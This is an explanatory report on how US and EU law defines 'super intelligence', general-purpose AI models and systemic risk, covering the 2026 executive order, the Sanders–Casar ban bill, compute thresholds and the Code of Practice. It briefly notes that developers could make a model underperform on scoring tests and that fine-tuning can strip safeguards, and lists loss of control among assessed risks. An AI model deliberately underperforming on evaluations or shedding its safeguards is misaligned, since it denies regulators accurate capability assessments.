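On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. He had explained his reasons to the United Nations a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake and that "super" was much more accurate (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

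The order does not create a category for unusually capable systems. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), "super intelligence" currently has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by people. A program that recommends films could qualify, although Hawley and Blumenthal reserve the same term for a possible threat to humanity.

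The order imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties, but it requires Trump's science adviser to propose a legal definition of super intelligence within 60 days, or by late November 2026. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute. Such a change could affect every law that relies on the current definition of AI, including laws unrelated to the most advanced models.

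A related proposal could reach private companies sooner. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as a violation of free speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. Such a rule could be enforceable, but it would only control what public companies call their technology and would not require them to make it safer.

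Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. Under the accord, an internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

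These commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", and no one has to decide first whether a model is superintelligent. The accord's subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the content better than the mention of super intelligence in its title.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves, and the accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology evolves. Arnold & Porter say it could have an indirect legal effect before then, because voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then consider the commitments when deciding whether a developer had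 been careless.

The new name also spread to diplomacy. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Washington had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (2026) in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. American agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the different names don't show that the governments disagree about which systems to discuss. An agreement to talk also creates no duty for developers.

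### Calls for a ban on superintelligence

Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence use the word in its more demanding sense. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. It doesn't name an authority to decide when a system counts as superintelligence or when scientific consensus is broad enough to lift the prohibition. That is reasonable in a petition, which is meant to show support for a goal, but a legislator who wanted to turn it into law would have to specify who makes those decisions.

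Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. People who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by scientists, would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill is a counterexample to the claim that legislators avoid the term, because its criminal prohibition would depend on whether a system was superintelligent.

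*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The 23 September announcement, republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Under the early wording, a prosecutor could have argued that leading models already on sale were illegal. The later wording makes that argument harder, but someone must still decide which domains count and whose performance to use for comparison.

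Both versions also cover an AI that is capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the government. Because this definition is based on capabilities rather than outcomes, the authorities could act before a disaster. But nobody can safely run a realistic test of whether an AI could overthrow a government, so evaluators would have to infer the answer from narrower tests, such as tests of hacking or deception. This uncertainty is more serious because the penalties could include prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

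In addition to its ban, the bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Common Dreams reports that Casar said the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input, and that it prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. These provisions could affect companies well before anyone agreed that a system was superintelligent.

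Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". The newspaper considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree even on less sweeping AI rules.

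## What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a prosecutor would have to prove that a system exceeds human performance across most domains. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is much easier to meet. A model only has to perform many different tasks competently, which models have done for several years. The definition is vague, so the European Commission added a numerical test, but some models meet the definition and fail the test, or the reverse.

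### From intended purpose to a category for models

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no category for general-purpose AI models. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, and software with many uses has no single intended purpose. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that responsibility for the safety of such systems might fall to nobody, or to companies unable to fulfil it.

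The Council, which represents member state governments, adopted its version of the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*, this version had a new Title IA for AI systems with many possible purposes. The OECD post quotes draft wording from the time that described a "general purpose AI system" as able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation, in many contexts and inside many other AI systems.

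The post objected that this wording did not separate general systems from narrow ones. A speech recogniser does one job, but hospitals, car makers and call centres can all use it. The post proposed counting tasks instead. Under its definition, a system is general-purpose if it can do several different tasks, either as it stands or after adaptation, and its developer did not specifically train it for all of them. The final Act also counts distinct tasks but omits the condition about training.

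Parliament's June 2023 position used the term "foundation model". According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, researchers had introduced the term in 2021 for models trained on massive amounts of data and then adapted to a wide variety of tasks. The term moved attention from the finished system to the model inside it. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct.

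The December 2023 compromise kept binding rules but divided them into the Act's two tiers. The final name, "general-purpose AI model", takes "general-purpose" from the Council and "model" from Parliament.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulating these models as a category is a mistake. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen tenants, and each use has its own dangers. The uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, so rules for the model end up broad but shallow. They recommend regulating uses and impacts instead. That is close to the 2021 proposal and has the same weakness, which is that a firm building on another company's model may be unable to find or repair a fault in it.

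### The definition in Article 3(63)

The definition has three conditions and one exception:

- The model "displays significant generality".
- It is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".
- It "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications".
- The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

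The Act doesn't define generality, but its recitals give some guidance. Recital 98 says that a model should count as general and competent if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the training data provides both the questions and the answers. For example, a program hides words in a text and the model learns to predict them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions this method only after the words "including where", so a model that achieved the same breadth with another method would still qualify.

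The second condition concerns what a model can do, regardless of what its provider sells it for. If the Canadian company marketed its model only for customer service, the model could still translate and write code. The Act doesn't specify how well a model must perform to be competent, or whose performance to compare it with. It also doesn't define when two tasks are distinct. Translating into Danish and translating into Swedish could count as one task or two, which affects how wide the model's range appears.

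Most models on sale easily meet the third condition, because other firms can connect them to their own products. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible exception, in which a developer uses cryptographic checks to make a model work only inside one device, such as a particular robot. Such a model could have broad abilities, but other firms couldn't build on it.

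The research exception applies only before a company places a model on the market. Keeping the model in-house does not always preserve the exception, because the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that used its own unreleased model to decide customers' claims could therefore be the provider of a general-purpose model.

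### The Commission's numerical test

The European Commission decided that it could not feasibly list every capability and task that would make a model general-purpose. Its July 2025 guidelines instead use a test that combines a training-compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

The Commission singles out language, including speech and computer code, because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It believes that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce very varied content.

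The 10^23 FLOP threshold is meant to match Recital 98. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission checked this against eight models that it doesn't name. It had proposed a different threshold during its public consultation, but changed it after dropping several reference models that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained purely for research.

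Two of the eight models show how the test can depart from the recital:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

Model A has more than a billion parameters and a great deal of training data, so Recital 98 suggests that it is general-purpose, but it falls below the Commission's threshold. Model C has too few parameters for the recital but passes the Commission's test. The provider of a model like A could not safely rely on that test alone, because the recital is part of the Act and a court might give it more weight than the guidelines.

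The Commission's other examples mostly show the test including too much. Each of the following models took 10^24 FLOP to train.

| What the developer trained the model to do | Meets the test, according to the Commission? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Process a broad range of text from the internet and other sources | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribe speech | Yes | No |
| Read text aloud | Yes | No |
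| Increase the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Compose music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because singing counts as speech | No |
| Produce sound effects, with some incoherent speech | Yes | No |
| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Predict the weather | No | No |

The negative answers in the last column assume that the model can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. In five of the eight rows, a model passes the test but still falls outside the category, so its provider has to check the wording of Article 3(63). The image example is also odd, though the mistake doesn't change the result. The test refers to models that make images from text, but a program that sharpens a photograph starts with an image.

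Cases where the test wrongly excludes a general-purpose model are harder to assess. The guidelines allow for such cases but give no example. Models that produce something other than language, images or video fail the test however much compute they use, so ESM3, a biological model that works with proteins, would seem to fail. The definition in the OECD post would have been wider here, because it was meant to cover MuZero, a system best known for playing games.

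### Scoring generality directly

The Commission has said it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Burden and colleagues designed a method for doing so in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

They start with 14 mental abilities, drawn partly from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their definition of AGI. To keep testing manageable, they reduce the list to four domains:

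- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The test material, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), is a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written criteria to grade how much of each ability a question demands. A simple sum hidden in a long report, for example, would demand a lot of searching and very little mathematics.

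Evaluators then give the model the questions and analyze the results one domain at a time. For each level of difficulty, they calculate how often the model succeeds, leaving out questions that are harder in some other respect. Otherwise a model might get a low score for reading because it could not do the calculation at the end. The model's score in a domain is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

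The last step is to decide from the scores whether a model counts as general-purpose. A regulator could set a minimum average score, or set a minimum for each domain and require the model to pass in, say, three out of four. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but they tested several thresholds on 15 language models. The table gives the average scores of seven of these models.

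| Model | Average score | At least 3.5? | At least 4.0? | At least 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
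| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method of averaging made little difference, far less than the threshold did. GPT-4o's abilities were fairly even, so it scored almost the same with an ordinary average (3.90) as with a geometric mean (3.87).

Burden and colleagues favour a threshold of about 4.0, which they say captures models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But by their own scores, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model fall short of 4.0, while a model with 14 billion parameters passes. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 would admit GPT-4o and the Llama model and exclude the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.02 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo would fail at any threshold they recommend considering, although people were already using GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT for all sorts of tasks in early 2023.

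The scale also lacks a comparison with human performance, which would make it easier to interpret. Burden and colleagues want each level to correspond to a share of the population, so that one person in a thousand could answer a question at level 3. Confirming that only one in 100,000 could answer the hardest questions would take about 100,000 participants, so they suggest estimating the upper levels from easier questions. All 15 models in the trial were language models, so the method is untested on the image and video models that the Commission's test covers.

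Wang and colleagues raise a broader difficulty. A test of a hiring model has a clear target, but a test of a general-purpose model does not, and the model's benchmark results are often a poor guide to how well it does real work. Burden and colleagues have a partial answer, because ADeLe scores can predict quite accurately which new questions a model will get right, though these are still test questions rather than real work. A developer could also escape the duties with a low score, so it would have a reason to make its model underperform. The method could help with disputed models near the compute threshold, but it is too demanding to replace the compute calculation, which a small firm can do in an afternoon.

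### Where the model ends

The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model". To find out how others use these terms, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met its criteria, and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models.

Many official definitions go back to the OECD, which in 2019 described a model as a representation of an AI system's environment. By 2024 it also described a model as the component that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD deliberately left legal responsibility aside, but European legislators used closely related terms to decide which company has which duties.

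The paper proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, meaning the exact calculations that use those parameters. Everything else in the product, such as the interface, belongs only to the system. Applied to a chatbot, this gives the following results:

| Component | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Yes |
| Adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to the original model | Yes |
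| System prompt, the standing instructions from the chatbot's developer | No |
| Database that the chatbot searches for answers | No |
| Setting that controls how varied the answers are | No |
| Filter that blocks harmful questions or answers | Sometimes, if it has trained parameters |

If the Danish firm gives its recruitment tool new instructions and a database of job descriptions, it changes the system but not the model. Training an adapter on past applications would change the model.

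This scheme is weakest on filters. The paper's table counts some trained filters as part of the model, but its discussion of the AI Act treats filters in general as parts of the system. Companies also sell models and filters together and call the whole package a model. The paper sensibly recommends that a company selling such a package still have the duties of a model provider.

The distinction between a model and a system can matter in criminal cases. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the model could already produce sexual content, but the court focused on their own choices, including changes to the system prompt and safety settings. The paper's definitions support the same conclusion, since the developers had changed the system and not the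 model. The court didn't need those definitions to reach its verdict, though, and the case also concerned the developers' intent.

The authors accept that their boundary is partly arbitrary, and they are unsure whether an agent's tools belong to the system. Their definitions also don't specify how much someone can change a model before it becomes a new one.

### When a modified model has a new provider

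Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model.

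The Canadian company used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose the Danish firm obtains a copy of the model and continues training all 70 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens of job applications. Using the same formula as before, the modification takes

6 × 70 billion × 2 billion = 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 0.013 per cent of the original training compute, so the Danish firm does not become a model provider. To reach the threshold, it would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount.

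The calculation changes if the Danish firm does not know how much compute the Canadian company used and cannot estimate it. The Commission then replaces the original model's compute with one of its two general thresholds:

| What the modifying firm knows | The modification must exceed |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, here 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Only that the original is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | A third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
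| Only that the original is a model with systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

For the Canadian model, the second threshold is 63 times lower than the first. The Danish firm would reach it after about 79 billion tokens, so it could take on duties because another company kept a figure secret. The firm would do well to ask for the original figure before starting a large modification.

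A firm that becomes a provider in this way must document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one is too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It made the threshold relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, and it did not want to discourage work on small models.

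The rule's main weakness is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out that a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards, while a large amount may have little important effect. The calculation would be the same if the Danish firm's 2 billion tokens had taught the model to comply with dangerous requests.

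The guidelines leave some room to deal with such a case, because the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third rule is only an indication of that. But the European Commission's FAQ describes the rule as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a firm in this position that had read the FAQ could reasonably believe it had not become one.

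As an alternative, one group of researchers proposes comparing how a model behaves before and after the change. Another would sort modifications by type, treating minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and the removal of safeguards as substantial. Either approach would catch more of the dangerous cases, but a firm could no longer determine its regulatory status by comparing two numbers.

### Whether the definition covers AGI

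An AGI model would easily meet the conditions of generality and competence. The case is harder when AGI depends on more than the model. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly with the software around it, and a company might likewise reach AGI only by combining a model with tools and memory. The model alone might then fall short of AGI, but it would almost certainly still be general-purpose, and the Act's rules for models would apply to it.

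An AGI that controlled machines and produced no language, images or video would fail the Commission's numerical test. It could still count as a general-purpose AI model, because the test is only indicative.

A more fundamental objection is that the Act largely does not apply to systems without an intended purpose, and an AGI might have none. This was a serious problem with the 2021 proposal, and it remains in the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules cover a recruitment or credit-scoring system because its provider intends it for that use. If an AI agent with a very broad assignment began to rank job applicants on its own initiative, it would be hard to say that anyone had intended it for recruitment.

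The Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies regardless of intended purpose. Article 3(63) defines these models by what they can do and where others can integrate them, and the upper tier depends on a model's capabilities or impact. The provider of an AGI model would therefore have to document it and, if it was among the most advanced, assess and reduce its systemic risks, even if nobody could say what the model was for. The objection holds for many of the Act's rules for systems, but the compromise of December 2023 largely answered it for models.

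The research exception leaves a larger gap, because an AGI that a company built and used only for its own research would fall outside the definition until the company placed it on the EU market.

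## What systemic risk means in AI law

A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market faces the strictest duties if the model counts as having systemic risk. Legislators took this term from financial regulation and had already used it in a law on online platforms. Its meaning has changed with each use.

### From banks to platforms to models

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will bring down many connected institutions. Suppose a bank collapses and cannot repay two others, which then cannot repay the banks that lent to them. Each of these banks might have looked healthy to a supervisor who examined it alone. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the term's entry into policy to a 1990 report by central banks, and its prominence in EU law to the 2008 financial crisis. An EU regulation of 2010 defines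 systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, uses the term "systemic risk" for harm arising from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law doesn't define the term, but it lists four groups of risks that these companies must assess: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health and children. A video platform can pose a systemic risk even when it works as its engineers intended, for example by recommending dangerous diets to millions of teenagers.

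| | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risk comes from | Connected financial institutions | Very large platforms and search engines | The most capable general-purpose AI models |
| Main harm | Disruption of the financial system and the economy | A list of social harms | Significant impact on the EU market, including through social harms |
| How it spreads | From one institution to the next | Among a platform's users | From a model into the products built on it |
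| Does the law define it? | Yes | No | Yes, in Article 3(65) |

The AI Act keeps financial regulation's concern with connections and the internal market, and covers a range of social harms similar to that in the Digital Services Act. Its main addition is to tie systemic risk to the most advanced technology. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform remains covered as long as it has enough users, however old its software. Hacker and colleagues consider that approach better, because an old model can still do widespread damage.

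Systemic risk is also harder to measure in AI than in finance. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that financial systemic risk refers to failures inside a system of banks and markets, while the risks of AI models also arise from their interaction with society. Economists can study a long record of financial crises, but researchers have much less evidence about, for example, how a general-purpose model might weaken democratic institutions.

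### The three parts of Article 3(65)

The AI Act defines risk in general as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it has three further characteristics:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
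- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build on the model to the people who use their products.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the Act's own examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital then lists concerns that international bodies have raised, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. The last example, a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community, is closest to the financial meaning of systemic risk.

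The recital is broader than the definition, mainly because the definition contains the word "specific". Biased content appears among the recital's examples, but models far from the frontier also produce it. Hacker and colleagues consider three possible meanings:

| What "specific" could mean | What would count as systemic |
|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | Very little, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation |
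| The most advanced models pose significantly more of this risk | Risks that grow substantially at the frontier |
| The risk comes from something the most advanced models can do, even if others can do it too | Almost any large-scale harm, including harm from ordinary text generation |

They would prefer the broadest meaning but conclude that the middle one fits the law best. Risk is a matter of degree under the Act, and recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with capability. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are unusual abilities of the most advanced models, which rules out basic text or image generation.

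The middle meaning awkwardly excludes any risk that old and new models pose equally, however serious it is. For example, some image models well behind the frontier can turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. A slight improvement at the frontier wouldn't make that risk systemic, even though thousands of people might already be victims.

False information is a harder case. Hacker and colleagues cite a study of literature searches in which GPT-3.5 produced false information 40 per cent of the time and the more advanced GPT-4 did so 29 per cent of the time. Both models are old, but if the risk falls as models improve, it hardly seems specific to the best ones. But a better model's remaining errors can be more convincing, so that more people act on them. The risk could therefore be higher at the frontier even if the error rate is lower.

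Another difficulty is that the reference to the Union market may cover only economic effects. A model that damaged elections without much affecting trade might then not count as posing systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues favour a wider reading, in which the Union market includes the legal rights that govern it. The wording partly supports this, because it allows harm to fundamental rights to be the cause of a market impact. But it still requires a market impact, and they recommend that legislators delete this condition.

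### A bar that moves

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models on record. Because the definition is relative, whether a model meets it can change even if the provider leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose a model released in January is the best in the world at finding flaws in software, but by the following January ten others are much better. The first model can still find the same flaws, and hospitals may still run the same vulnerable software, but its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that if progress slowed and many models became equally good, it would be hard to tell which were the most advanced.

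The definition also leaves open how to compare models with different strengths. One model might lead in biology and another in programming, while a third is second-best at everything. Article 3(64) doesn't specify whether a model must match the leaders in one field, in most fields or overall.

A moving bar is useful if the aim is to supervise only a small group of leading developers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they describe the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition. They urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They also wanted it to keep updating the compute threshold above which a model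 is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, because that threshold doesn't move by itself.

Carey calls the definition recursive, because it uses advanced models to define advanced capabilities. In practice, evaluators can avoid circularity by comparing a new model with models they have already tested. A company planning a model has a more practical problem, because it must predict both its model's capabilities and what competitors will release in the meantime.

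### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Article 51 sorts models into the two tiers. Read literally, it means that a provider whose model has high-impact capabilities must meet the stricter duties, and no one first has to show that the model poses a systemic risk.

Hacker and colleagues disagree. They argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also pose a risk that meets the full definition in Article 3(65). Otherwise the law would cover a highly capable model that poses no systemic risk, perhaps because its nearly perfect guardrails stop it from carrying out dangerous requests.

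On a web page about the Code, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as "risks from the most advanced models". If that is what the term means, whether a model poses systemic risk depends largely on whether it is among the most advanced.

Both sides could cite an exception in the Act. Carey notes that a provider whose model meets the threshold can argue that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it should not be classified as having systemic risk. This supports Hacker and colleagues, because the exception would make little sense if risk were irrelevant to classification. But because the burden is on the provider, it also suggests that the Commission doesn't have to prove the risk first.

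The literal reading with this exception is more workable. The stricter duties include finding out what systemic risks a model poses. If those duties began only after someone had established a systemic risk, a developer that never looked for one might never become subject to them. Guardrails are also a poor reason to exempt a model at the outset, because users may get around them and because the duties include assessing how well they work.

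### Thirteen categories of risk in the literature

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what academics regard as systemic risks. They searched three databases for works that combined terms for AI with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact". They tested two versions of the search and chose the one with the higher share of relevant results, about 25 per cent compared with 13 per cent.

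The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and settled disagreements by discussion. That left 112 documents to check in full, and 86 of these met the criteria. After a rapid review of the 86, Uuk and colleagues listed 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources, meaning factors that contribute to harm. The sources include races between developers, people's tendency to trust a machine's answers too much, and "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations depend on the same model and share its faults.

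The taxonomy shows which risks academics worry about, but not how likely or serious each one is. Uuk and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether the risks were plausible. They included only works in English, many of them not peer-reviewed. Their search terms also made a broad result more likely. They quote Article 3(65) but use "systemic risk" for any large-scale threat to society, and they include papers about AI in general. No paper had to show that a risk was greater in the most advanced models, so a category can appear in the taxonomy without meeting the Act's definition.

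### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much narrower in what it always requires. Providers that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
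- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

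The Code also addresses the other risks in the taxonomy, but gives most of them a weaker status. The comparison below matches categories by subject, so some overlaps are only partial.

| Category in Uuk and colleagues | Place in the Code |
|---|---|
| Control | Always assessed, as loss of control |
| Warfare | Always assessed, as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk |
| Security | Partly covered by cyber offence |
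| Democracy; information | Partly covered by harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination; economy; environment; fundamental rights; harms to non-humans; power | Providers must consider them when looking for further risks |
| Irreversible change | A characteristic that can make another risk systemic |
| Governance, meaning failures of regulation and oversight | Not listed |

To identify further risks, a provider first lists those its model could pose. It draws on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. The provider must consider what it knows about similar models, past incidents and near misses, as well as information from the AI Office.

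Next, the provider analyses the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the three parts of Article 3(65). Six others help to show that a risk is systemic:

- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can develop faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

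The provider also considers where each risk might come from. Possible sources include the model's abilities, such as planning far ahead, and its tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. They also include how people use the model, such as the tools they connect to it and the amount of human oversight. The provider then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, and must analyse those as well as the four that the Code specifies.

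Two providers could follow this process honestly and reach different conclusions. Hacker and colleagues believe that environmental damage qualifies, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy. A provider might reply that its model accounts for too small a share of Europe's energy use to have a significant effect on the market. The Code doesn't specify whether to judge that effect for one model or for all models together.

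Hacker and colleagues criticise the Code for leaving fundamental rights out of the four specified risks, apart from a brief reference under manipulation. They describe the result as a compromise between people focused on extreme dangers and those more concerned with harms such as discrimination. Carey, writing about the drafts, expected developers to concentrate on risks they could measure technically. That worry is reasonable for the further risks, because the provider decides whether they belong on its final list. Uuk and colleagues found that systemic harms often build up gradually, as climate change does. A test run shortly before release may miss such harms.

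### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a new model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus, while older models give only general information found in textbooks. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities because the new model makes the task significantly easier. A serious threat to public health is reasonably foreseeable, and an outbreak would affect the EU market.

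The condition about the value chain fits less well, because a virus spreads from person to person, not from a model's provider to the firms that build on it. But the model's ability to help can spread through the value chain, since every product built on the model may offer the same help unless its maker blocks it. One malicious user would be enough, which matches the Code's description of a few people causing disproportionate harm.

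The answer could change if an older model that anyone can download already gave nearly the same help. The new model would add little to the risk, and its provider could argue that the risk was not specific to the most advanced models. A provider that had signed the Code would still have to assess the risk, because biological risks are among the four on its fixed list, which is clearer than the definition in this case.

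### The same bias in many employers' tools

The Danish firm's recruitment tool is built on the Canadian company's model. Suppose many other firms use the same model in their own tools, and it consistently underrates applicants who have taken time off to care for children.

If ten employers each used a tool that wrongly rejected 20 per cent of these applicants, and the tools' faults were unrelated, the chance that all ten would wrongly reject a given applicant would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten used the same model and it gave her the same result each time, the chance would be 20 per cent. In practice, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because employers give their tools different instructions and advertise different jobs. But when many employers share a model, its mistakes can exclude an applicant from much of the labour market.

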